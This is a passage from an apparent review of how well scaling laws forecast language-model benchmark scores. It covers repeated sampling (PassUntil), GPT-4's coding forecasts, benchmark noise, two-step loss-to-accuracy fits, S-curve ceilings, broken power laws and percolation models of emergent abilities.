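Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. The first series was trained on code and the second on code and ordinary text. They fitted the law to the six smaller models in a series and predicted the success rate of the largest. Besides HumanEval, they used two BIG-bench tasks: Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a row of emojis, and Date Understanding, which requires reasoning about dates.

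A single line for a whole test can be misleading, because questions differ in difficulty. Two HumanEval problems show by how much.

| Parameters | Success rate on an easy problem | Success rate on a hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 billion | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.1 billion | 5.1% | 0 |
| 0.2 billion | 35% | 0 |
| 0.5 billion | 36% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 billion | 57% | 0.19% |
| 1.5 billion | 80% | 0.81% |

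The average of the two columns follows the easy problem almost exactly, although the hard one has far more room to improve. A straight line through the three non-zero points for the hard problem gives a success rate of about 1.6% for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues therefore fitted each question separately and averaged the predictions. Where a question had too few successes for a fit, they extrapolated the loss on a reference answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relation between loss and success rate on easier questions.

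| Task and model series | Actual rate | One fit for the whole test | Separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

In the first and best-known of these results, the separate fits missed the actual value by only 0.05%. Some of that precision was probably luck, since the errors in the other three rows were 2.9%, 1.7% and 19%. Separate fits beat the single fit on three of the four tests and did worse on Emoji Movie.

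The forecasts also extrapolated only a short way in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and took about 2.5 times as much compute to train. On Emoji Movie, the largest model was still so weak that one attempt at each of the 41 questions would have given a score of zero about 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues made an advance by finding a trend that an ordinary test would miss, but on this task they hadn't yet tracked it through a sharp rise in performance.

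### Improvement that speeds up

Other tasks didn't follow a straight line. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model has to pick up an odd rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, α increased with model size, so a line fitted to the smaller models would have underestimated the larger ones. They call this "accelerated emergence". On the other three, one or two of the smallest models had no success in 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the curve.

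Hu and colleagues prove that if the success rate of each step in a task follows the law, needing several steps to go right makes improvement slow down rather than accelerate. The overall rate improves quickly at first, as the fast-improving steps get better, and is then held back by the slowest, so the line on their plot flattens.

They suggest instead that a model may have more than one way of solving a task, and that the best one determines its success rate. Suppose that one method succeeds with probability exp(−8/N^0.1) and another with probability exp(−20/N^0.6), with N in arbitrary units. The first works better up to about N = 6, and a forecaster who extrapolates only from models in that range will predict a success rate of 0.6% at N = 100. The second method will succeed 28% of the time at that point. It improved smoothly throughout, but the overall success rate did not reflect this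 improvement while the first method was better.

This explanation fits the five curves better than a straight line does. It also has more adjustable constants, and Hu and colleagues fitted it to results they already had. They acknowledge that they haven't predicted such tasks in advance. The possibility of a second method is a serious problem for a forecaster without access to the model's internals, because measuring the first more precisely doesn't help.

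### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding results

OpenAI had already tried a much longer extrapolation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The company fitted this formula, where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants:

−(mean of ln(pass rate)) = α/C^k

For a single problem, this is the same law as in PassUntil, with compute in place of parameters. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published plot covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.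 A separate forecast of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code was also accurate. It used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Leaving out the hardest problems matters a great deal for thresholds. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one problem that a small model never solves would make the mean useless. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given many attempts. It suspected that the same law held for the rest but couldn't test this. The prediction's success shows that a skill already present at a low rate in small models can be predictable over a thousandfold increase in compute. It doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted GPT-4's results on the 15 hardest problems, where a jump from zero was most likely.

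People usually quote the average pass rate, which can be much higher than the rate implied by the mean of the logarithms. If a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, its average pass rate is about 25%, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to 5%. OpenAI had forecast the mean of the logarithms, not the 67% it published as GPT-4's HumanEval score. It also withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation.

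The same document describes a trend that reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, and the task had featured in a competition for finding such declines, but GPT-4 did much better. Extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong direction, and more sampling wouldn't have helped, because the decline before GPT-4 was already clear.

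Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, published a test of a similar formula on Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 128 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, and added a constant to the formula to represent error that no amount of compute removes. They then predicted the results of the model trained with the most compute using only the results of models trained with less. For a single attempt per problem, the forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Even then, the error in −ln(pass rate) was about 10%. At a true pass rate of 1%, an error of that size puts the predicted pass rate off by a factor of about 1.6.

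OpenAI extrapolated ten times further, perhaps because it had sorted its problems by difficulty and trained its small models to make this kind of prediction. In the Pythia fit, the constant for a single attempt was about 2, which, oddly, would cap the pass rate at 14% however much compute a developer used. That may reflect Pythia's training data, but it may also mean that results from weak models provide little information about where a curve will level off.

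### Signal and noise in benchmarks

Repeated sampling reduces only one source of error, the luck of individual answers. A model's score also moves up and down as training continues. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much this matters for forecasts. They define the two quantities as follows:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar compute

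noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last few checkpoints of one training run

On a benchmark with a high signal-to-noise ratio, the scores of good and bad models differ by more than a model's score fluctuates during training. In experiments with 25 training datasets, this ratio accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how reliably small models ranked the datasets in the same order as large ones. Noise alone accounted for 43% of the variation between benchmarks in the error of forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's score. Heineman and colleagues suggest that the noise in the large model's score sets a lower limit on forecast error, and that a forecast with a smaller error was lucky.

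The most effective change was switching the metric to bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Heineman and colleagues used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict either this quantity or the benchmark's usual score for the 13-billion-parameter model. Some of the errors follow, as percentages of the true value.

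| Benchmark | Error with the usual score | Error with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 7.6% | 27.8% |
| Average score on all 30 benchmarks | 2.3% | 0.4% |

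Errors fell on 73% of the benchmarks, and they fell most on mathematics and programming, where small models almost never produce a correct answer. But the table's two columns report errors in different quantities. Converting bits per byte into a success rate magnifies the error for long answers, so the table overstates the benefit for predicting how many problems a model will solve.

Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints of each small model helped less. With bits per byte as the metric, it reduced the error on GSM8K from 7.5% to 3.9% and on the 30-benchmark average from 1.03% to 0.86%, but the error on ten individual benchmarks stayed the same or rose slightly.

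A shorter test can be better. Keeping only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios made dataset rankings based on small models 2.6 percentage points more reliable. Heineman and colleagues suspect that the discarded subjects contain more faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios, though chance alone would give about seven.

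Checkpoints from one run can't show whether a small model was badly trained. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, trying different training settings such as the learning rate. With four combinations of settings per size, they found no usable law, but with 256 the law was accurate. Larger models were much less sensitive to the settings. A forecaster who tunes the small models carelessly may therefore mistake the effect of poor settings for an effect of size.

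### Where more attempts don't help

PassUntil requires a check that is fast enough to run 100,000 times and almost never wrong. Such checks exist for programs and arithmetic, but not for essays or research plans. Hu and colleagues propose using another language model as the judge. At very low success rates, however, even rare wrong acceptances would outnumber the real successes. If the judge wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand, a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will appear to succeed about a hundred times as often as it does.

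Guessing causes a similar problem. Hu and colleagues restrict their method to tasks where a guess is almost never right, which rules out multiple-choice tests. They had to remove nine of the 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film titles were common words, such as "It", which small models produced by accident about as often as large ones. On multiple-choice tests, more sampling gives a more precise estimate of how often the model picks the right option, but it doesn't separate knowledge from guessing. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice performance to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. A forecaster therefore has to predict that probability too.

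The number of attempts needed to measure a success rate rises in inverse proportion to the rate. At a rate of one in 100,000, each success takes 100,000 attempts on average. On HumanEval, where Hu and colleagues stopped at 10,000 attempts per problem, a model that solved nothing would still generate 1.64 million answers. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer attempts. It assumes that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two adjustable constants, and fits the curve to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. It also devotes most attempts to the hardest problems. With 10,000 attempts in total, the method was more accurate than earlier ones at predicting the share of problems a model would solve at least once in many attempts.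 It extrapolates to more attempts by the same model, so a forecast for a larger model still needs a scaling law.

The distribution of success rates across problems matters because models with the same average can solve very different shares of the problems over many attempts. A model with a 1% chance on every problem will solve 63% of them at least once in 100 attempts, while a model that always solves one problem in a hundred and can never solve the others will still have solved only 1% after a million attempts. Kazdan and colleagues assume that every success rate is above zero, and their formula predicts that the share of solved problems approaches 100% as attempts increase. This prediction must fail at some point on a test that includes impossible problems.

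A language model that samples from its full range of tokens gives every possible answer some probability, so its success rate is never exactly zero, even if it has learned nothing about the task. A model that produces random digits, for example, has one chance in ten billion of writing a given ten-digit number without any ability to do arithmetic. Sampling can distinguish this model from one that has begun to learn arithmetic only if the second model succeeds often enough to measure. After 100,000 failures on a question, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.003% on the success rate. The true rate may be just below that and rising with scale, or it may be so small that no practical number of attempts would produce a success.

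## Extrapolating from compute to loss to test scores

Repeated sampling produces usable scores only for models that sometimes succeed, but loss can be measured for every model because each gives the correct answer some probability. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate the loss from small models to a large one and convert the result into a test score. Meta forecast its Llama 3 model's score on one benchmark this way. The conversion is the weak point because loss can fall for a long time before the score changes.

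### The two-step method

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, applied the method to two target models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on about 5 trillion. Their "ladder" was 16 small models with the same architecture and data mixture as the targets. They trained four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Together, the 16 models used less than 1% of the targets' compute.

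The first step predicts the task loss L, the loss on the correct answer in bits per byte, with a formula of the same form as the Chinchilla law. In the second step, an S-shaped curve converts L into accuracy:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss halfway up the rise, k is the steepness, and a and b set the floor and the ceiling. Each benchmark has its own constants. For MMLU they are:

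L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

When the loss is high, accuracy is 26%, close to chance, and it rises as the loss falls. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these formulas give a loss of 0.75 and an accuracy of about 52%, but the model scored about 49%. Most of that gap comes from rounding the published exponents to two decimals, since the original forecast missed by only 0.6 points. The errors in percentage points on all eight benchmarks were as follows.

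| Benchmark | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 10.4 | 11.1 |

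The 7-billion-parameter model used about 80 times as much compute as the largest model in the ladder, and the 13-billion one about 200 times as much, so the small errors are impressive. But part of the rise had already happened within the ladder, where MMLU scores went from about 27% to 39% according to the fitted formulas.

### The same questions in another format

These forecasts use a format called ranked classification. Testers measure the model's loss on each option separately, as a continuation of the question, and count the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. In the usual multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model answers with a letter.

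In the letter format, the small models scored no better than chance. Bhagia and colleagues tracked the two target models through training and found that accuracy stayed at chance, rose rapidly, and then climbed slowly. Within each run, the rapid rise came at the same time on every benchmark, around 70,000 training steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and around 20,000 for the larger one. This suggests that the models were learning to answer with letters, since they are unlikely to have learned physics and social skills at the same time.

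The rise came at about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs in one run and 1.3 × 10^22 in the other, calculated from the batch sizes. With only two runs, the agreement may be a coincidence. But both figures lie in the gap where Wei and colleagues placed the rise on MMLU in 2022. The largest ladder model used only 2 × 10^21 FLOPs.

To forecast final scores in the letter format, Bhagia and colleagues had to fit the S-curve to checkpoints of the target models taken after the jump. The forecasts for MMLU were off by only 0.3 and 0.4 points, but they used data from as far as halfway through the smaller target model's training run and a quarter of the way through the larger one's, so they could not have predicted the jump.

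### Fitting the score directly to compute

Researchers at Apple tried leaving out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their scores:

−ln(accuracy) = A/F^α

F is training compute in FLOPs, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. OpenAI used this law for GPT-4's coding results, and Krajewski and colleagues applied it to average accuracy. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted the constants to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and forecast accuracy for runs up to 6.7 times larger. They also made two-step forecasts from the same runs for comparison.

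| Method | Average error, in points | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct law with one change of slope | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two steps, S-curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.4% |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to the conversion into accuracy, which magnifies any error in the forecast loss. In their results, the direct law's error averages 2.0 points across twelve individual benchmarks and is largest, at 5.6 points, on the word problems of GSM8K.

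Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error above 30 points when they predicted accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step. Their formula had seven constants to fit to 16 finished models, while the Apple law has two, and they extrapolated more than ten times further. The evidence therefore favours the direct law for short extrapolations, and nobody has compared the methods fairly for long ones.

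Neither result is much evidence about thresholds. Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than five points above chance because those scores were too noisy, and they report that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond a level of compute that differs between tasks. That level also depends on the training data. When they trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of web text, accuracy on general questions still rose with compute, but accuracy on mathematics and programming stayed at chance.

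### Pooling other people's models

Training a ladder costs money, and outsiders rarely have the developer's data. They can instead collect the scores of models that many developers have already released. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this in 2024, inferring a few underlying factors from the models' scores and using them in place of scale. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) object that this and similar S-curve methods are usually fitted to data that includes models already past the threshold, and so don't predict the jump.

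*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, after later training. The researchers pooled about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with that much compute exceed. At 10^24 FLOPs, the curve gives 54% on the hardest competition problems in MATH and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

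Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curve to one period's models and tested it on the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. But a curve drawn at 100% everywhere would also miss by only two points, so they also used a measure that penalises a curve for being too high. On that measure, the S-curve's error was about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. They tested only amounts of compute that the earlier models had covered, so the study contains no evidence about larger models.

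A capability threshold can move because the score attainable at a fixed model size can rise over time. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, and on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who expected models of this size to remain poor at mathematics would have been badly wrong.

### From log-probability to a multiple-choice score

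In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the point at which multiple-choice scores stop being predictable. They tested five families of open models on twelve benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between a model's training compute and its score. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always gave a better score. They repeated this for each quantity in the calculation that turns log-probability into accuracy. The results on ARC-Challenge were:

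| Quantity | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | about 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | about 90% |
| That probability divided by the total for all listed options | about 40% |
| Accuracy (1 if the correct option has the highest probability, otherwise 0) | lower still |

Converting log-probabilities to probabilities doesn't change these correlations, because they depend only on the order of the models. The correlations drop sharply when the calculation includes the probabilities of the wrong options. For example, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% answers correctly if the three wrong options have 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them has 50%.

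More training can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one even as the loss improves. As a model learns what answers to such questions look like, it might raise the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 4% and that of a tempting wrong answer from 0.5% to 6%. In these models, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

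These effects don't cancel out over many questions, because accuracy depends on which wrong option gains probability and by how much. The Brier score, a smooth metric that Schaeffer recommended in 2023, doesn't solve the problem because it also depends on the wrong options. Its correlations with compute were about as weak as those in the third row. The order from log-probability down to accuracy held in at least 82% of cases across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the correlations.

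Part of the final drop is an artefact of right-or-wrong scoring. Suppose eight models of increasing size attempt a question and only the largest gets it right. The score never falls as size increases, but the rank correlation between size and score is only 0.58 because the first seven scores are tied. Such ties don't affect the fall from 90% to 40%, since both of those quantities are continuous.

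Bhagia and colleagues also tried forecasting with a loss that takes the wrong options into account. It predicted accuracy more reliably than ordinary task loss did, but it was harder to extrapolate, and its values were so close together that small errors mattered a great deal. On PIQA, accuracy rose from chance to 83% as this loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65. Using it instead of task loss increased the error in the forecast of the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 0.6 points to 9. Loss on ordinary web text gave the lowest average error over the eight benchmarks, at 2.2 and 3.2 points for the two models, but did worse than task loss on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two largest tests. A forecaster has to choose which loss to use for each benchmark before the large model's scores are known.

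### Why early scores don't fix the threshold

Even a perfectly smooth S-curve can be impossible to extrapolate from its beginning. Suppose that a score y follows

y = C/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where x is the logarithm of compute, C is the ceiling, and x₀ is the midpoint, at which the score reaches half the ceiling. Far below the midpoint, the exponential is much larger than 1, so we can ignore the 1:

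y ≈ C·e^(k(x − x₀)) = (C·e^(−k·x₀))·e^(kx)

Early scores determine k and the product in brackets, but not C and x₀ separately, because doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint up by (ln 2)/k leaves the product unchanged. A skill that will level off at 20% can therefore look the same early on as one that will reach 100%. In this example, both scores at first grow tenfold for every tenfold increase in compute.

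| Compute (FLOPs) | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 10^24 | Ceiling 20%, midpoint 2 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10^22 | 0.99% | 0.95% |
| 10^23 | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| 10^24 | 50% | 17% |
| 10^25 | 91% | 20% |

The only early sign of the ceiling is a slight bend. With one more term in the approximation, the curve falls below a pure exponential by a fraction of about y/C, the score divided by the ceiling. At a score of 1%, the shortfall is 1% of the score if the ceiling is 100% and 5% if the ceiling is 20%. Telling these two curves apart at 10^22 FLOPs would take roughly 270,000 attempts, and the result would be evidence about the ceiling only if the true curve had exactly this shape.

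Guessing makes the problem worse. On a four-option test, the scores in the table would start from a 25% chance level instead of zero. With 1,000 questions, luck typically moves the score by about 1.4 points, enough to hide the whole rise at 10^22 FLOPs. At 10^23, the two curves are only 2.4 points apart. The forecaster also has to know the chance level precisely. Krajewski and colleagues estimated it by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores.

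The forecasts described above avoid the problem by assuming a ceiling. Bhagia and colleagues add an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to every fit, partly because the curve can otherwise degenerate when the ladder models are weak. The Apple law has a built-in ceiling of 100%. This assumption is reasonable for a test that a perfect model would pass, but a wrong ceiling shifts the predicted threshold as well as the predicted maximum score.

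The forecast still depends on the choice of curve. If a score rises from 10% to 20% with a tenfold increase in compute, the Apple law predicts 46% after a further hundredfold increase. An S-curve of the kind above, with the same ceiling and data points, predicts 56%.

### Curves with a break

A more flexible formula can describe a flat stretch followed by a steep one. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed joining several power laws smoothly together. With one break, their formula is

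y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is usually an error rate or a loss, and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute or the number of training examples. Ignoring the constant a, the curve on a log-log plot falls with slope c₀ until x reaches about d, and then with slope c₀ + c₁. A small f makes the break sharp. Each further break adds another bracket with three more constants.

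Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones. It gave the best extrapolation on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next best formula was best on 14% and 10%. Those are strong results, but unless they state otherwise, the data they fitted already included the region around a break, so the results show that the formula can extrapolate past a break the forecaster has seen.

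Before a sharp break, the constants that describe it have almost no effect on the data. With c₁ = 2 and f = 0.1, the bracket lowers the error by 0.02% when x is half of d, which is too small for any realistic experiment to detect. When x is twice d, the bracket cuts the error to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Forecasters may need data from beyond a break in a scaling curve to extrapolate the curve accurately. Caballero and colleagues trained networks to do four-digit addition using different numbers of examples, averaging over 1,000 runs for each number to reduce noise. The break came at about 415 examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only if their data included training sets of at least 720 examples.

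*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most fitting methods give a single best-fit curve with no uncertainty range. If the curve might break beyond the fitted data, a realistic range would often be very wide.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide trends that a forecaster could use. Wu and Lo collected the answers of 56 models to MMLU's 14,042 questions and sorted the questions into ten groups by how much probability the smaller models gave to the right option. As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again. These trends roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to rise for the second time. Five BIG-bench tasks showed similar patterns to varying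 degrees.

One hard question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of only 18%. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question didn't include the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation does worse than one that guesses at random.

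Wu and Lo turned this into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They split the questions into three groups by difficulty, fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two forecasts. The method predicted the rise on MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian better than an S-curve fitted to the same small models.

This is one of the few attempts to forecast a jump entirely from models below it, but Wu and Lo knew where the jump was. They identified the threshold by eye and used it to decide which models to include in the fit. They also chose the type of curve after seeing the patterns. For the hard questions they used a quadratic, which must rise again after its lowest point, so the choice of formula guaranteed part of the predicted improvement.

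The questions in the easiest group may not be easy, either. One asks how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, with options of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. The smaller models assigned these options probabilities of 44%, 30%, 17% and 9%, respectively, which may simply reflect a bias toward options near the top of the list.

### How often the trends hold

Published successes could make test scores look more predictable than they are if researchers mostly write about benchmarks that follow smooth trends. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and plotted each score against pretraining loss. Only 18 (39%) followed a smooth trend that became a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were noisy, showed no trend or rose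 suddenly.

A straight line fit only 39% of the tasks, but the other 61% may still be predictable in principle. Tasks with a sudden rise counted as failures because a straight line didn't fit them, although an S-curve did. Noisy tasks might be easier to predict if they had more questions. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. But the tasks were standard, and a forecaster who assumed a straight line would have been wrong more often than right.

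Small changes in the experiment could also change the result. In the earlier study, scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell as loss improved. Models from a second study, tested with a different number of answer options, showed a clean trend. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar.

Even the text used to measure loss made a difference. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on a dataset called RedPajama seemed to start improving at a higher loss than models trained on another dataset, C4, when loss was measured on C4. The order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. A threshold stated as a level of loss is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also names the text used to measure it.

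### What small experiments can establish

Lourie also led the October 2026 study of very small models, with a partly different team. The team found that its scaling law for loss, fitted to thoroughly tuned models, held for a model with 268 million parameters, about eight times larger than any used in the fit.

Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, levelling off at very different losses. Small models are far from the lowest possible loss, so they provide little information about its value. The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate for the same reason, but here the problem affects the loss forecast, which is supposed to be the easier half of the two-step method.

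Assumptions about the lowest possible loss can change which network design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared a design that rescales the signals before each block of calculations with one that rescales them afterwards. When they let each design have its own lowest possible loss, their extrapolation favoured rescaling afterwards, but only at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they assumed that both designs had the same lowest loss, rescaling beforehand remained better. They recommend comparing designs at sizes close to those tested and treating long extrapolations with caution.

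They are more optimistic about using loss to compare models. Models trained on the same data to equal pretraining loss tend to have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. Whether new abilities appear at particular levels of loss is a separate question. A developer can therefore use small models to find out which design reaches a given loss with the least compute, without knowing what a model will be able to do at that loss. Even this comparison is unreliable if the training data change, because equal loss then no longer implies similar abilities.

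## When the jump is in the model itself

A forecaster can correct for a strict metric or a short test, but neither correction helps if the model itself learns abruptly. Abrupt learning is hard to study in large language models because each training run is expensive and nobody knows exactly which skills a benchmark question requires. Researchers therefore train small networks on artificial tasks, where they control the data and can repeat a run hundreds of times. Some of these networks improve suddenly even when measured by a continuous metric such as loss. The cause of the jump determines how much of it an outside observer could have foreseen.

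### Tasks that need several skills at once

If a task requires several skills and their failures are independent, its success rate is the product of the rates for each skill, as with the tokens of an exact-match answer. Five skills at 50% each give 3%, and five at 90% give 59%. With skills, however, a forecaster can test each one separately and multiply the results. This works only if the list of skills is complete. If four skills are at 95% and an untested fifth is at 1%, the forecaster will predict 81% but the model will score 0.8%.

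In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The training images showed a large red circle and three other objects, each differing from it in one feature (shape, colour or size). The researchers then asked for unseen combinations. The networks first memorised the training images, then learned combinations one feature away from a training image, and finally learned the small blue triangle, which is two features away.

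Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying three probabilities, one per feature, so their choice of metric partly explains the sudden rise. Their finding about the order of learning is more useful to a forecaster. The structure of the training data determined which combinations of features the model learned first, and combinations of rare features took considerably more training. Someone who knew the data could have predicted both the order and the extra training without looking inside the network.

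Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to use a scaling law alone to derive how skills improve in combination. They assume that each passage of text requires a random set of skills, and that a model's errors on questions about the passage track its excess loss, the part above the unavoidable minimum. Under the Chinchilla law, training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute and roughly halves the excess loss. They prove that their guarantee for single skills then extends to pairs of skills, and after another tenfold increase in both parameters and data, to groups of four.

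The proof joins passages two at a time and counts a joined passage as wrong if the model errs on either half. Once the error rate per passage has halved, joined passages are wrong about as often as single passages were before. Each joined passage also draws on twice as many skills, which can be grouped into random pairs, so the earlier guarantee for single skills now applies to pairs. For example, if the error rate on each skill falls from 10% to 5%, the model will fail on at least one of two independent skills 9.75% of the time.

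With 10,000 basic skills there are over 400 trillion groups of four, far too many for a training corpus to cover. A model that handles even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways it never saw in training. But Arora and Goyal's theory predicts gradual improvement over most skills, and gives no threshold for any particular one. They acknowledge that, without knowing the mechanism, they can't predict how fast loss will fall within a subject such as mathematics or science.

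### When separate facts join up

Some jumps may come from the way facts connect. A graph of the training text could have entities such as "man" and "lawyer" on one side and properties such as "tall" and "walks" on the other, with a link for every pair that appears in the text. If the text mentions tall men, tall lawyers and men who walk, a chain of links joins "lawyer" to "walks". A model could then infer that lawyers walk, even if that pair never appears in the text.

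Percolation theory describes how such chains form as random links accumulate. At first the graph consists of many small clusters, and a new link adds only a node or two to one of them. Once the clusters are larger, each new link is likely to join two of them, and soon a single cluster contains much of the graph.

Suppose there are m entities and n properties, and each possible link exists with probability p. An entity then has about pn properties, and each of these belongs to about pm entities, so two steps along the links lead to about p²mn other entities. Chains die out if this number is below 1 and keep growing if it is above 1. The threshold is therefore

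p = 1/√(mn)

which amounts to √(mn) links in total. In a very large graph with equal sides, 10% fewer links than this leave no large cluster. With 10% more, the largest cluster contains 18% of the nodes, and with twice as many it contains 80%.

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2025), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues tested this idea on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They invented a language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Every sentence had to follow a grammar and give an entity only properties of its own class. The model learned to write sentences freely, unscramble sentences and write sentences containing given words. Since nearly every training sentence was new, the number of training steps also measured the amount of data.

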